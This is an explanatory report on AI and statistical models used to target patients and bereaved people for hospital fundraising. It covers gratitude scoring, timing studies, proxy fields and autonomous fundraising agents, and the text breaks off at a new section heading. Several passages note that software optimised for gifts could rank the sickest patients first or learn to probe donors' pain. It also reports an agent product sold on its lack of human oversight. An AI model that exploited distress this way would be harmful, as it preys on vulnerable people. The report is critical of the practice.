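# Using AI to solicit people in illness, grief or crisis

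## What soliciting people at vulnerable moments means

Hospitals, charities and companies have always had to decide whom to ask for money and when. Many now make that decision partly with statistical and AI models that rank people by how likely they are to give or buy. The ranking can lead an organisation to people who are ill, bereaved or in crisis, because fear or fresh gratitude can make people more willing to say yes. Grateful-patient fundraising, in which a hospital asks its current or former patients and their families to donate, is a well-established practice of this kind in the United States.

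*Hospitals Check To See If Patients Are Donor-Worthy*, a 2019 report by KFF Health News (then Kaiser Health News), describes two patients with opposite feelings about hospital fundraising. Marcy Grupp, a 66-year-old retired television engineer, spent three hours in the emergency room of St. Clair Hospital in Pittsburgh with a painful kidney stone. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, paid the bill. A month later the hospital wrote to ask for a "gift of gratitude" in honour of a doctor or other caregiver. Grupp thought the care had been good, but she resented the letter. She wasn't rich, she felt she had already paid, and she didn't believe that a hospital with nearly $48 million in net income needed her money.

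Martin Faga, 77, a former head of Mitre, a large non-profit federal contractor, was in Inova Fairfax Hospital in Virginia with serious heart problems. He kept praising his nurses, and one of them emailed Mary Myers, a hospital fundraiser. Myers came to his room to talk about the role of philanthropy and arranged to visit him at home a few weeks later. Faga had assumed that a health system with $3 billion in annual revenue did not need his money. Myers told him that donations were essential for staff training and equipment, and he gave $200,000. He was happy to have been asked, and said that without her he would have given no more than a couple of hundred dollars.

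Faga had better grounds for complaint than Grupp, judging by timing alone. Myers came to Faga's bedside while he was seriously ill, whereas Grupp was at home with a letter she could throw away. Grupp's objection had little to do with her health; she thought the hospital had no good claim on her. A patient's later opinion is therefore a poor guide to whether the patient was fit to be approached, and Faga's contentment is no evidence about people who had the same visit and felt cornered.

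### Solicitations and vulnerable moments

A solicitation is an unrequested approach that asks a person for a gift, a purchase or a sign-up. The St. Clair letter is clearly one. Bedside visits are harder to classify. Bill Littlejohn, chief executive of the fundraising foundation at Sharp HealthCare in San Diego, told KFF Health News that when he calls on wealthy inpatients, "I'm not asking them for money". He thanks them for choosing Sharp and mentions that it relies on philanthropy. He makes no request, but the conversation prepares patients for one, much as Myers's chat with Faga did. A reviewer who looked only at the message containing the word "donate" would miss the part that happened at the bedside. It is safer to treat the whole sequence as one solicitation that begins at first contact.

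A vulnerable moment is a period in which illness, grief or crisis makes a person less able to weigh or refuse a request. Pain, sedation or a sleepless week at a relative's bedside makes a request harder to weigh. Refusing is harder when the person depends on whoever is asking, and this may be true even for a patient who is thinking clearly. Prokopetz and Lehmann (2014), in *Physicians as Fundraisers*, warned that patients may fear that saying no to an appeal involving their doctor will damage the relationship or affect their treatment, particularly if the illness is life-threatening or the same doctor treats other members of the family. Nancy Berlinger, a bioethicist at the Hastings Center, contrasted hospitals with universities and opera houses, which also screen their supporters for wealth but which people choose, whereas a sick person needs the hospital and needs to trust it.

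This report is about temporary vulnerability, which can start with an ambulance ride and be over in six weeks. It can affect people whom nobody would otherwise think to protect, such as a retired chief executive. Advanced age or a cognitive disability, by contrast, may affect how a person deals with fundraisers for years, and an organisation can record the fact once and act on it from then on. The two kinds of vulnerability can overlap, as they may in a frail widow the week after a funeral, but they call for different safeguards. A rule that protected only the old and the disabled would miss most people in a cardiac ward, but it would be insulting to treat everyone who had ever been in one as incapable. Safeguards for temporary vulnerability therefore depend as much on when a person was vulnerable as on who they are, and a hospital usually has the date.

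### How a hospital programme runs

Every night, software at many hospitals compares the list of patients with public data such as property records, political contributions and gifts to other charities, and estimates how much each person could give. Fundraisers call this first step wealth screening. Littlejohn said Sharp screened up to 400 patients a night and added about 10 to 20 of them to its database of potential donors.

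Patients who look like promising donors may get a visit from a hospital executive, and perhaps a bathrobe or a nicer waiting area for their family. Littlejohn said they are unlikely to know that wealth screening helped prompt the visit. Since a 2013 change to the privacy rules under HIPAA, the US law that limits how health providers and insurers use patient information, fundraisers can also see which department and doctor treated a patient.

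Doctors and nurses supply names too, as Faga's nurse did. In the American Hospital Association's *Hospital Fundraising That Heals*, Sage Bolte, chief philanthropy officer at Inova, the hospital system Faga gave to, described how this usually begins. A relative thanks a clinician for saving their mother's life and asks what the family can do in return, and the clinician suggests talking to a colleague on the foundation team. Littlejohn estimated that doctors' conversations with their own patients prompted 20 percent of patient donations at Sharp. Prokopetz and Lehmann cite a 2010 randomised trial in which training sessions for doctors increased the number of such referrals.

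Healthcare fundraisers' own rule is that clinicians introduce patients to them and fundraisers ask for the money. "No doctor should ever ask for money," Alice Ayres told the podcast Value Health Voices. She heads the Association for Healthcare Philanthropy, the fundraisers' professional body. But Prokopetz and Lehmann found that some doctors raised the subject themselves with wealthy patients who had recovered from a major procedure.

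Letters reach far more people than visits do. Many hospitals write to all their insured patients, including those with little wish or ability to give, so a person of ordinary means like Grupp can easily receive a letter. The wording can mislead even doctors. Patricia Lech, a retired surgeon, received a letter several months after a joint replacement at New England Baptist Hospital in Boston. It invited her to honour one of her doctors with a gift, and she wrongly took this to mean that the doctor would benefit directly.

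### How old and how large the practice is

Hospitals were considering whether to prompt patients to give well before anyone could screen them as potential donors. In January 1887 the British magazine *The Hospital* published *The Gratitude of Hospital Patients*, by "A Practical Philanthropist". The article described a former patient of St Thomas's Hospital who had given it a small mahogany bookcase and 150 books, then raised "the desirability of prompting patients" to do the same.

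Prompting patients to give is now a profession. A 2016 survey by the Advisory Board, a consulting firm, found grateful-patient programmes at 68 of 108 hospitals. KFF Health News, citing the Association for Healthcare Philanthropy, reported that donations to US hospitals rose from $6 billion in 2004 to more than $10.4 billion in 2017. The association's *AHP Spring 2024 Journal* (2024) reports that its 7,000 members raise more than $11 billion a year.

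The Association for Healthcare Philanthropy's newest benchmarks, for fiscal 2024, show wide differences in the amounts organizations raise. The top quarter of US respondents each raised more than $32.0 million, according to its *Overall Revenue* list. Its *2025 High Performers* page puts the threshold at $50.3 million for large health systems and $8.4 million for community hospitals. In its commentary on the previous year's survey, the Association for Healthcare Philanthropy (2024) attributed much of the 15-year rise in median revenue to hospital mergers and to more large systems taking part.

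Fundraisers make the share of this that comes from patients sound more certain than it is. Bolte put it at "more than 85%" of philanthropic support. Blackbaud's *Healthcare Philanthropy as Strategic Revenue*, a blog post from a company that sells fundraising software, cites the Advisory Board and attributes about 88 percent of large gifts to patients and their families. But commentary from the Association for Healthcare Philanthropy shows that corporate gifts and government funding together made up 36 percent of revenue across its respondents, which leaves at most 64 percent for everyone else. Academic medicine depends even more on institutions. The AAMC's *2025 Fundraising Data* (2026), a survey by the association of American medical schools and teaching hospitals, covers 119 institutions that averaged $105.8 million each in private support. Of that, $70.2 million came from foundations,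 companies and other organisations. Sharp's share, two-thirds of $34 million, seems more believable for a hospital with a strong programme. The higher percentages probably describe gifts from individuals, or large gifts only.

Even on the lower estimates, the incentive to fundraise is strong. Hospital foundations keep about 77 cents of each dollar they raise, according to the association's figures as quoted by Blackbaud. Blackbaud calculates that a health system with a 1.3 percent operating margin would need nearly $77 million in patient revenue to match $1 million in net donations. Financial strain strengthens the incentive. In *Philanthropy as a High-Return Revenue Source*, Betsy Chapin Taylor (2025) told hospital trustees that health organisations were turning "more urgently" to philanthropy as federal budgets tightened. Taylor runs a fundraising consultancy and has an interest in that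 message, but hospital executives say similar things. Bolte expects donations to "keep the lights on" at some health systems.

### What AI adds

Sharp was already screening its patients for wealth every night without anything most people would call AI. A wealth screen can identify a rich patient, but it can't help determine whether this is the week to approach her, because her wealth is much the same the day before a heart attack and the day after.

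Machine learning adds data that change as the illness does. The Association for Healthcare Philanthropy's *How AI Increases the Impact of Your Grateful Patient Program* describes older predictive models as snapshots, built on a few measurements and soon out of date. Newer models use many more data points and can rescore everyone regularly, in principle every day. Scott Rosencrantz of GOBEL, a firm that builds such models, argued that a person's experience with an organisation predicts giving much better than wealth does. Vendors sell the resulting scores under names such as "gratitude score". At the Carle Center for Philanthropy in Urbana, Illinois, GOBEL's model ran on files drawn from electronic medical records, and gift officers fed doctors' reactions to the suggested names back into it. Carle's operations director, Angie Lancaster, found doctors more receptive to a search for grateful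 patients than for rich ones.

That change of emphasis is kinder in one respect, since it no longer reduces patients to their wealth, but it also ties the choice of whom to solicit to what happened during their illness. When Carle's compliance staff were uncomfortable about sharing one data point, they and Lancaster looked for alternatives that might serve the same purpose. The association presents this as an example of creativity, but a regulator might ask whether the substitutes were proxies, meaning permitted data fields that reveal or stand in for a forbidden one.

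Software can also infer feelings from text that people wrote for some other reason. *How AI is Helping Healthcare Leaders Translate Patient Experience Data into Action* (White, 2026) describes how Tennessee Orthopaedic Alliance runs sentiment analysis on patient survey responses to improve patient safety. Nothing suggests that the group uses the results to raise money, but a tool that can find frightened or angry comments could, with little change, find deeply grateful ones. Its use in fundraising is easy to foresee but little documented.

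Generative AI then writes the message. An article by Nathan Chappell and Taylor in the association's spring 2024 journal describes how a predictive model uses giving history, clinical data that HIPAA permits and digital interactions to find likely donors, and a generative model then drafts an email tailored to each donor's history and interests. Chappell and Taylor present this as a generic illustration, so the higher contributions they promise are a forecast. They also expect the technology to give fundraisers more time to meet people face to face. That may happen, but bedside fundraising has always been limited by staff, because someone had to read the list, judge whether a visit was decent that day, and walk down the corridor. Software that scores the patient, then writes and sends the message, doesn't need those people, so their judgement is lost unless it is built into the system's rules.

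### Who is involved, and what a reviewer has to ask

The person approached may be the patient, but is often a spouse or child, who may be in a worse state and whom the hospital knows less about. The deployer is the organisation that uses the model to approach people, such as a hospital, a charity or a company with something to sell. In hospitals, it can be unclear who the deployer is. Ayres estimated in the American Hospital Association's *Philanthropy as Strategy* that about half of US hospitals and health systems raise money through a separate foundation, so the letter may come from a different organisation from the one that gave the care.

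The developer, which makes the model or tool, may be a specialist such as GOBEL or a general AI company whose chatbot drafts the appeal without the company knowing about the hospital. If the appeal is an advertisement, an advertising platform delivers it and often decides who sees it. Regulators set the outer limits, starting with the US Department of Health and Human Services, which writes the HIPAA privacy rules. These parties know and control different things. For example, the hospital knows that a patient had surgery on Tuesday. The developer may not know this, but it can build a product that won't run until the hospital enters a date before which nobody may be contacted.

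Anyone who has to approve such a system can take the questions in this order, because each answer depends on the ones before it:

1. What does the model predict, from which data, and does it choose the moment as well as the person?
2. Would the approach take advantage of someone who is less able to weigh or refuse it?
3. Does HIPAA allow this use of patient information, or does it require the patient's signed permission?
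4. Do other privacy, consumer-protection or AI laws forbid the approach or attach conditions to it?
5. How long must the organisation wait after an illness, a death or a crisis, and whom should it never approach?
6. Who checks that the controls work, and who has the power to stop a campaign?
7. What should the developer have refused to build, or restricted, before the deployer bought it?

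## How a model chooses whom to approach and when

Companies that sell donor-scoring models seldom publish how the models work. But GOBEL, whose model ran on patient files at Carle, patented its method in *Gratitude prediction machine learning models* (US patent 11,640,445, 2 May 2023). The inventors are Chad Gobel and Nathan Chappell, and The Gobel Group, LLC, of St. Petersburg, Florida, owns the patent.

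Gobel Group launched Futurus Group in 2019 to sell the model, according to *Futurus Group files patent for AI-based gratitude prediction model* (May, 2019). The Association for Healthcare Philanthropy describes GOBEL as "formerly Futurus Group". GOBEL received its first patent on gratitude scoring in July 2022, and *Healthcare philanthropy predictive modelling tech gets second patent from US Government* (May, 2023) reported the second.

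A patent may cover more than its owner's product does, because it defines what the owner can stop competitors from doing. At Carle, gift officers discussed the model's suggestions with doctors, but the patent also covers a system that sends the messages without that discussion.

### From patient record to contact list

The system starts with a file on each person, which in some cases holds more than 1,000 numbers. Gobel and Chappell list clinical inputs such as the departments and doctors that treated the patient, the number and length of appointments, and whether these were inpatient or outpatient. The file also includes insurance details, answers to satisfaction surveys, how much the hospital received for the care, and whether an insurer or the patient paid. The hospital can add age, marital status and profession, and outside companies can supply estimated wealth and gifts to other charities.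 A "like" on the hospital's social media page can also be included.

The patent's claims do not include diagnosis among the clinical inputs. But the services it covers include psychiatry and drug and alcohol rehabilitation, so a department's name could reveal as much as a diagnosis. The system may check whether a patient has opted out before it processes the data. The patent does not establish whether HIPAA allows fundraisers to use all these inputs.

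Next, the developer trains the model on past patients, using a cut-off date. Suppose today is 1 December 2026 and the cut-off is 1 December 2025. For each patient, the model receives what the hospital knew up to the cut-off and a label, which is 1 if the patient donated between the cut-off and today and 0 if not. Training adjusts the model until its outputs match those labels as closely as possible. The developer can then run it on current patients, giving each a gratitude score between 0 and 1. Gobel and Chappell's sample screen shows a patient with a score of 0.82.

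The software ranks people by this score alone or combines it with wealth. If it multiplies the two, a patient with a score of 0.02 and $5 million ranks above a patient with a score of 0.5 and $150,000, because the products are 100,000 and 75,000. It can also sort everyone into four groups, by high or low wealth and high or low gratitude. Another sample output lists each doctor's patients with their assets and gratitude scores, which a fundraiser would want before asking that doctor for an introduction.

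The system then uses the ranking to produce a contact list. High scorers might get a personal visit, and lower scorers a letter or a phone call. The patent's first claim, which defines the invention at its broadest, includes generating this list, sending the communications automatically, and retraining the model after a set time, such as a month. The system can recalculate everyone's score once a day.

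Daily rescoring can determine when a patient is asked, even though no step in this process predicts the best day to ask. If a patient has an operation on Tuesday, the hospital's records change, and by Wednesday her score may have passed the threshold for the contact list. If people in the training data tended to give soon after treatment, and the inputs show how recent the treatment was, new patients will tend to reach the list soon after their own treatment. The first claim has no step that holds a message back because someone has just been ill.

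### What the label leaves out

The model learns to predict only the label, so a reviewer should look at it closely. A 1 could stand for Faga, who was happy to have been asked, or for a woman who gave because she was afraid of offending her surgeon. A 0 could stand for someone who threw the letter away in disgust or someone who never received one. The label does not record regret, distress or complaints.

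Elder Research built a donor model for a large medical centre that predicted whether a patient would begin a "philanthropic relationship" with the centre. In *Predicting Gratefulness* (2017), the firm's Will Goodrum explained that it decided against predicting gifts directly because months or years can pass before a patient is able to give, and the data rarely show when a person decided not to give, or why. By the company's own figures, in a test on known donors who lacked the "philanthropic relationship" label, the model put 75 percent of them forward for review, against 5 percent of the overall population. Goodrum left the timing to a fundraiser because recovery times vary widely between treatments.

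Goodrum was also open about what such a model is meant to detect. The emotional event that leads someone to give is usually missing from the data, so Goodrum suggested finding a proxy for it or estimating a person's "susceptibility" to it. A model that does this well would find people who are thankful, but it might also find people who are distressed rather than thankful, and its accuracy figure would not show the difference.

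GOBEL's main claim is that its model is four to five times as good as wealth screening at forecasting who will give. That may be true, but wealth screening estimates how much people could give and was never a good predictor of whether they would. A better forecast of gifts also doesn't show that more of the people approached were in a fit state to decide.

### Propensity, uplift and timing

Buyers often hear that a model "predicts giving" without learning which of several quantities it estimates. A propensity model estimates the chance that a person with characteristics *x* will say yes:

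*p(x)* = P(gift | *x*)

The model should estimate the chance that a person will donate if asked, but its training data may mix people the hospital asked with people it didn't. GOBEL's gratitude score is a propensity score based on this kind of mixed data, although its inputs can include the number of earlier requests.

An uplift model estimates how much the request changes that chance:

*u(x)* = P(gift | *x*, asked) − P(gift | *x*, not asked)

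A loyal donor might have a 40 percent chance of giving to a hospital without a letter and 41 percent with one, while a recent surgical patient might have a 0.5 percent chance without a letter and 3 percent with one. A propensity model would rank the donor first because she is more likely to give, but an uplift model would rank the patient first because the letter raises his chance by 2.5 percentage points and hers by only 1. To estimate uplift reliably, the hospital has to leave some people out of a mailing at random and compare their giving with that of the people who received it.

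Uplift, the change in a person's likelihood of giving that a request causes, is usually the better measure of whether a campaign works. A campaign can use it to avoid asking people who would have given anyway, as well as people whom a request would put off, for whom uplift can be negative. But it may be the more dangerous target when people are vulnerable. If a patient agrees to give only for fear of losing a doctor's goodwill, that counts as uplift, and the model will rank similar patients higher.

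Timing can enter the same formula if the hospital compares requests sent on different days:

*u(x, t)* = P(gift | *x*, asked on day *t*) − P(gift | *x*, not asked)

A time-to-event model approaches timing in another way. It estimates the hazard, which is the chance that a person gives on day *t* after having given nothing before then:

*h(t | x)* = P(gift on day *t* | no gift before day *t*, *x*)

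The chance of a gift by day *t* is then

*F(t | x)* = 1 − [1 − *h*(1 | *x*)] × [1 − *h*(2 | *x*)] × … × [1 − *h*(*t* | *x*)]

If the hazard is 0.1 percent a day for the first 30 days and 0.02 percent a day for the next 60, the chance of a gift is about 3.0 percent by day 30 and 4.1 percent by day 90. Most of the giving happens in the first month, so a fundraiser who saw these numbers would want to write early. This kind of model also treats someone who has not given yet as undecided, whereas GOBEL would label them 0. However, it can't separate the effect of the day from the effect of the letter unless letters went out at different times for reasons unrelated to the patients.

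Products on sale don't always fit neatly into one of these categories. Marts & Lundy's *Grateful Healthcare Giving* advertises a model that uses a patient's "healthcare journey" to predict, in near real time, whether they will give in the next 12 months. The model estimates propensity over a fixed period, but frequent updates would let a hospital also use it to decide when to ask.

### How a model can select the sickest patients first

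A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen without anyone intending it. A hospital has 3,000 recent patients, 1,000 from each of three departments, who all last visited on the same day. It can afford 1,000 letters a month for three months, and each patient gets one. Its software has estimated the following chances of a gift.

| Department | Visits in the past 90 days | If asked on day 30 | If asked on day 60 | If asked on day 90 |
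|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncology | 9 | 2.4% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Cardiology | 4 | 1.6% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Dermatology | 1 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The software's only instruction is to get as many gifts as possible. Writing to the oncology patients on day 30, the cardiology patients on day 60 and the dermatology patients on day 90 should bring 24 + 12 + 6 = 42 gifts. The reverse order, which is the gentlest, should bring 6 + 12 + 9 = 27. No order should bring more than 42, so the software writes to the oncology patients first. With an average gift of $50, this should raise $750 more than the gentlest order.

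The software records each patient's department, number of visits and date of last visit, but has no field for vulnerability. Deleting the department would change the ranking little, because nine visits would still predict more gifts than four. If a manager then removed the visit count, the amount the hospital received for each patient's care would probably produce much the same order. Multiplying each patient's score by wealth would move some rich dermatology patients up the list, but the sicker of two equally rich patients would still rank higher.

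The result depends on the table's assumptions that sicker patients are more likely to give and that their willingness fades faster. A large study of hospital mailings supports both.

### What happened when letters arrived later

Chuan, Kessler and Milkman (2018), in *Field study of charitable giving reveals that reciprocity decays over time*, used records from a university hospital system with eight hospitals, which mailed its donation appeals in batches. Everyone whose first visit fell in July or August 2014, for example, got a letter on the same date in September, so a patient first seen on 1 July waited about two months longer than one first seen on 31 August. Patients didn't know the mailing dates, so they couldn't plan their visits around them. The length of the wait was therefore close to random, and the researchers found no link between the wait and patients' age, sex, marital status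 or state of residence.

The main analysis covered 18,515 outpatients who received an appeal after their first visit to the system. The appeal came 24 to 132 days after the visit, with a median of 68. Only about 154 people (0.83 percent) gave, and the average gift was $49.14.

Each extra 30 days of delay in asking reduced the chance of a gift by 0.30 percentage points among patients in the same batch, after adjustment for hospital and department. The reduction was 0.25 points after further adjustment for number of visits and demographic differences. These are drops of 36 and 30 percent relative to the average donation rate of 0.83 percent. The researchers suggested that asking a month sooner could raise donation rates about as much as offering to match every gift.

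The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. The 95 percent confidence interval around the 0.25-point estimate runs from almost zero to about half a point. The study's *Supporting Information* (2018) also gives results for 149,817 patients, including people who had used the hospitals before. In that group the fall was 0.09 to 0.11 points from an average of 0.61 percent, a relative fall of about 15 to 18 percent. Some of those patients had earlier visits that the researchers couldn't observe, which may have blurred the effect. Even so, fundraisers can't assume the 30 percent figure will hold for every mailing list.

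The difference between departments matters more for vulnerable patients. Three physicians rated the departments by how serious their cases were, and all three rated oncology, cardiology and surgery highest. Of the 6,257 patients who visited those departments, 1.29 percent donated, and each 30-day delay cut their chance of donating by 0.74 to 0.78 percentage points. Of the 8,495 patients who visited only the other rated departments, 0.62 percent donated, and delay made no significant difference. The gap between the two groups was statistically significant, but the groups included only about 81 and 53 donors, respectively.

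Chuan and colleagues think the most likely explanation is gratitude, which is strong at first but soon fades. Milkman told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that forgetting was an unlikely cause because nobody forgets having had surgery. But the researchers could not rule out other causes. Medical bills may have left seriously ill patients with less to give over time, and some patients may have become too ill to answer a later letter. Kessler acknowledged in the same interview that the researchers also couldn't separate the pleasure of giving from guilt about refusing.

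Dependence on the hospital is another possible explanation. The oncology, cardiology and surgery patients had made an average of 4.6 visits by the time the letter went out, compared with 2.8 for the others, and many were probably still in treatment. An early letter may have reached them when they were most thankful, or when they least wanted to disappoint the hospital. The donation records would look the same in either case.

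The study covered only outpatients and small gifts by post, so it can't show how an inpatient like Faga responds to a fundraiser at the bedside. The data also excluded patients under 40, behavioural health patients, hospice patients and people on Medicaid (the public insurance programme for people with low incomes). Nobody in the main sample received a letter within three weeks of a first visit, although a co-author later told Knowledge at Wharton that "faster was simply better".

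Milkman also said they had found no sign of a backlash against early letters. But they were looking at donations, and even among patients who got the earliest letters, more than 98 percent gave nothing. In the donation data, a patient who resented the letter as much as Grupp did would have looked the same as one who forgot about it.

### The "gratitude window" in vendors' marketing

Vendors were making stronger claims about timing than this, with less evidence. Advisory Board's *No time to waste in your grateful patient strategy* (2019) draws on a survey of 2,000 patients and relatives to place the peak of a "window of generosity" within a month of discharge, and recommends quick outreach over polished outreach. TrueSense's *8 Tips to Acquire Grateful Patient Donors* puts the drop later, with response rates falling by half between 90 and 120 days after treatment. Windfall's sponsored post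 *In Grateful Patient Fundraising, Timing Is Everything* (2023) compares hospital fundraising to fishing in a river, where a fish that swims past may be gone for good.

One of Windfall's customers uses software that combines the date of a patient's last visit with estimated net worth and a propensity score to determine whether the patient gets a set of welcome emails or personal attention from a gift officer. CCS Fundraising, a consultancy, offers a sample record for a cardiology patient seen 14 days earlier. The suggested first message acknowledges the recent visit and features an interview with the patient's own doctor, but doesn't ask for anything yet.

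Kindsight's *Capture the Gratitude Window* (2026) promotes a webinar on how Kettering Health increased its end-of-year giving from grateful patients by 169 percent. The figures provide little evidence of a gratitude window. Kettering wrote to 17,628 patients instead of 7,500, and the number of gifts rose by 89 percent, so gifts per patient contacted fell by about a fifth. The average gift rose by 42 percent, perhaps because screening found wealthier people. The appeal was also timed to the end of the year, not to each patient's discharge.

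The claims also contradict each other. PhilanthroPy is an open-source code library for scoring donors. Its *Preprocessing Reference* describes a function that marks patients as ready to approach from 90 to 365 days after discharge, but its guide, *Build Grateful Patient Features*, describes patients as warmest between 6 and 24 months. The windows may differ because large gifts take longer to arrange than small ones by post. A buyer should still ask for the data behind any claimed window, and whether the vendor varied the timing at random. If the timing wasn't random, early letters may seem to work better only because fundraisers wrote first to the people they expected to give.

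### When a permitted field stands in for a forbidden one

Hospitals can try to protect patients by keeping certain fields out of a model. This works only if the remaining fields don't carry the same information. A field *Z* is a proxy for a withheld fact *S* if knowing *Z* changes the probability of *S*:

P(*S* | *Z*) ≠ P(*S*)

Suppose 5% of patients have cancer, but 90% of those with more than eight visits to a particular clinic do. Anyone who sees a count above eight can be fairly sure the patient has cancer, even without seeing a diagnosis. Almost every field in a hospital record reveals something about illness, so a reviewer has to check how much each field reveals and whether the model relies on it.

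USC's 2017 advisory *When Federal Privacy Rules and Fundraising Desires Meet* allows fundraisers to use broad department names, such as oncology, but not a diagnosis. That distinction will mean little to most people who receive a letter because of an oncology visit.

Developers can also build a proxy on purpose. The PhilanthroPy library includes a "clinical gravity score" for finding donors, which is a rough measure of how ill a patient has been. The score multiplies the patient's number of hospital visits by a weight for the department. The library can also add up the weights that US hospitals use in billing, which are higher for treatments that consume more resources. PhilanthroPy describes the tool as "HIPAA-safe" and explains that oncology visits are more strongly associated with giving than urgent care visits are. It is unclear how widely hospitals use the library.

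The mailing study shows how ambiguous such fields are. In the main paper, Chuan and colleagues use the number of visits within 132 days as "a proxy for sickliness", but in the supplement they take a return visit within the same period as a sign that the patient was satisfied. Both readings are reasonable. A vendor may be right that its model detects satisfaction through repeat visits, but the same model will also detect people who keep coming back because they are ill.

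Carle's search for substitutes, after compliance staff balked at sharing one data point, is harder to assess because the Association for Healthcare Philanthropy names neither the data point nor the substitutes. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the exchange protected patients. If the withheld field was an exact date of birth, for instance, an age band would reveal less and might predict giving almost as well. But if it was a diagnosis and the substitute was a count of visits to an infusion clinic, the fundraisers would have recovered most of the information compliance had withheld. Carle could have checked by trying to predict the withheld field from the substitutes, since a more accurate prediction would mean that the refusal had protected less.

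*Are covered entities unnecessarily giving fundraisers PHI on patients*, a post on the privacy site DataBreaches.net, proposes replacing the date of last service with a field reading "Initiate contact no earlier than". This is sensible because it gives fundraisers an instruction instead of a medical fact. But if the hospital always adds the same interval, such as 60 days, anyone can subtract it to recover the date of the visit. Rounding the contact date to the end of a month would make the visit date harder to work out.

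Gift officers in Carle's programme also fed doctors' reactions back into the model, a safeguard that data fields alone can't provide. A doctor may reject a name because approaching that patient wouldn't be decent, which a record of gifts can't show. The safeguard's value depends on recording the reason, because "too ill to approach" should stop contact with that patient, while "not very friendly" is only evidence about who is likely to give.

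### Language models and fundraising agents

Most of the inputs in GOBEL's patent already exist as fields in a database. A language model can create new ones from ordinary text. It can read a nurse's note that a patient wept and kept thanking the staff, then rate the patient's gratitude and distress for a scoring model to use. It can do the same with transcripts of phone calls or with chats on a hospital's website. Medical researchers already use language models to extract details about cancer from clinical notes, so doing this for fundraising would require little new technology. This use in fundraising is poorly documented. If a hospital adopted it, a scoring model trained only on gifts would give weight to distress whenever distress predicted a gift. The hospital could instead use the distress rating to put the patient on a suppression list, the list of people whom a campaign must not contact.

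Agents that approach people themselves are much better documented, though mostly by the companies that sell them. Givzey, a Boston company, introduced its "Virtual Engagement Officers" in 2024 through a venture called Version2.ai. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The A.I. That's Already Raising Money* reports that in early tests at 13 institutions, including a hospital, donors had to opt in and the agent's avatar made clear that it was not a real person. The agent then gained direct access to a widely used donor database, so it could answer questions about a person's past gifts, according to NonProfit PRO's *Givzey Autonomous Frontline Fundraiser Gains Memory with Blackbaud Integration*.

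Institutions adopted the agents quickly. Indiana State University (2025) announced that its foundation was adding a "fully autonomous" one in March 2025. Two months later, University of Toledo's *UToledo Foundation Embraces Innovation with AI Engagement Officer* introduced Doug Reynolds, an agent with a human name and face. Each agent manages about 1,000 donors by email, text message, avatar video and notes handwritten by a robot, according to The NonProfit Times' *Autonomous AI Fundraisers Already Raising Millions*. At the time of that report, about 150 agents had brought in more than $4 million from over 25,000 gifts, or roughly $160 a gift.

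The sums have grown since. Givzey (2026) reported in March 2026 that its agents had raised more than $10 million, with a largest single gift of $100,000. Pulse 2.0's *Givzey* gives a total of more than $20 million across 200 partner organisations five months later. These totals combine healthcare with universities and other charities. They also don't show how much of the money donors would have given anyway. Measuring that would require a comparison with similar people whom no agent contacted.

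Health organisations are among the users. Parkland Health Foundation, which raises money for a health system, was an early partner. Its chief fundraiser, Daniel Sullivan, told Givzey that the agents helped with "donors we can't otherwise reach". In April 2026 Givzey released a new version of an agent for planned gifts, which donors arrange in advance and often leave in their wills. Givzey's *As Planned Giving Departments Face a Capacity Crisis* (2026) presents the lack of human oversight as an advantage over rival products. Illness and bereavement are common reasons for thinking about a will, so the lack of oversight deserves particular care here.

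Larger suppliers have followed with their own agents. Kindsight (2026) made several available to fundraisers in September 2026, including one for planning trips, and Blackbaud's *What Is Agentic AI and Why It Matters for Social Impact* appears alongside a "Development Agent" for personalised contact with donors. No hospital appears to have reported connecting an autonomous agent to a daily feed of newly treated patients. But all the parts are on sale, and the automatic sending in GOBEL's patent shows that fundraising companies have thought about combining them.

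Donors have not become more comfortable with AI-personalised appeals as the practice has become more familiar. *Donor Perceptions of AI* (Chappell and Koshy, 2026) surveyed 1,020 US donors that September. It found that 70.2 percent were concerned about bots that pose as people on a charity's behalf, and 40.3 percent were uncomfortable with appeals personalised by AI, almost the same share as in 2024. Chappell co-invented the gratitude patent, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate donors' doubts. The survey covered donors in general, so it can't show how a patient would feel a week after surgery.

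Unlike a letter, an agent also has to decide whether and when to ask for a gift after its first message. If a donor replies that their husband died last week, the agent has to stop, offer condolences or keep pursuing a gift. Before buying the product, a hospital should test how the agent responds to such a reply, and find out whether it has access to treatment dates and whether the developer trained it to maximise gifts.

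## How advertisers have used illness, grief and crisis

A hospital usually knows the date of an operation or a death, but most advertisers don't. Those that wanted to reach people at a bad time have had to find out in other ways. College recruiters asked people directly, while other companies tracked phones, bought lists of people with particular illnesses, or inferred moods from what people did online. People now also describe their troubles to AI assistants, some of which carry advertising.

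### Recruiters who looked for pain

Vatterott, a chain of for-profit career colleges based in St. Louis, listed "Recent Divorce" and "Experienced a Recent Death" among the profiles of students it wanted to enrol in its 2007 training material for recruiters. The profiles also included pregnant women and people in drug rehabilitation. Vatterott told recruiters that such people decided more by emotion than by logic, and that "pain is the greater motivator in the short term".

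The list became public because the US Senate's HELP Committee, which handles health and education, demanded internal documents from 30 for-profit education companies. The committee's majority staff published their findings in 2012, also drawing on recordings by undercover government investigators who had posed as prospective students.

Other companies had methods for finding the pain during the sales call. At ITT, a technical college chain, recruiters could use a "Pain Funnel", a list of increasingly hurtful questions. It began with "tell me more about that" and ended with "Have you given up trying to deal with the problem?" The recruiter then presented a degree as the way out. ITT's lawyers told the committee that the company had not sanctioned the funnel. But Laura Brozek, a former recruiter, had adapted it from a sales course that ITT paid for. She wrote that more than 100 employees had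 received it and that she had submitted it to headquarters for an award. Kaplan called its version "ARTICHOKE", because the recruiter peeled back layers to reach the pain. Kaplan said that one document describing the technique had gone out of use by early 2008, but the committee also cited Kaplan job aids from 2009 and 2010 that taught the technique.

The Senate HELP Committee's *Vatterott Education Holdings, Inc* reports that Vatterott charged $24,500 for a diploma in information security, while the local community college charged $4,383 for a similar qualification. Of the Vatterott students who began repaying federal loans in 2008, 26.6 percent defaulted within three years, compared with 12.3 percent across all colleges. Vatterott's associate-degree students were less likely to withdraw than those at for-profit colleges as a group, at 39.7 percent compared with 62.8 percent. These figures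 don't separate out the students Vatterott recruited after a death or a divorce, so they can't show whether those students fared worse than the rest.

A federal ban on paying recruiters by the number of students they enrolled took effect in July 2011, before the report came out. The ban addressed the incentive to use such scripts. That incentive matters for anyone buying a fundraising agent, because software rewarded for gifts could learn to ask about a donor's troubles and follow up on the saddest answer, even if nobody had written it a pain funnel.

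### Locations, lists and predictions

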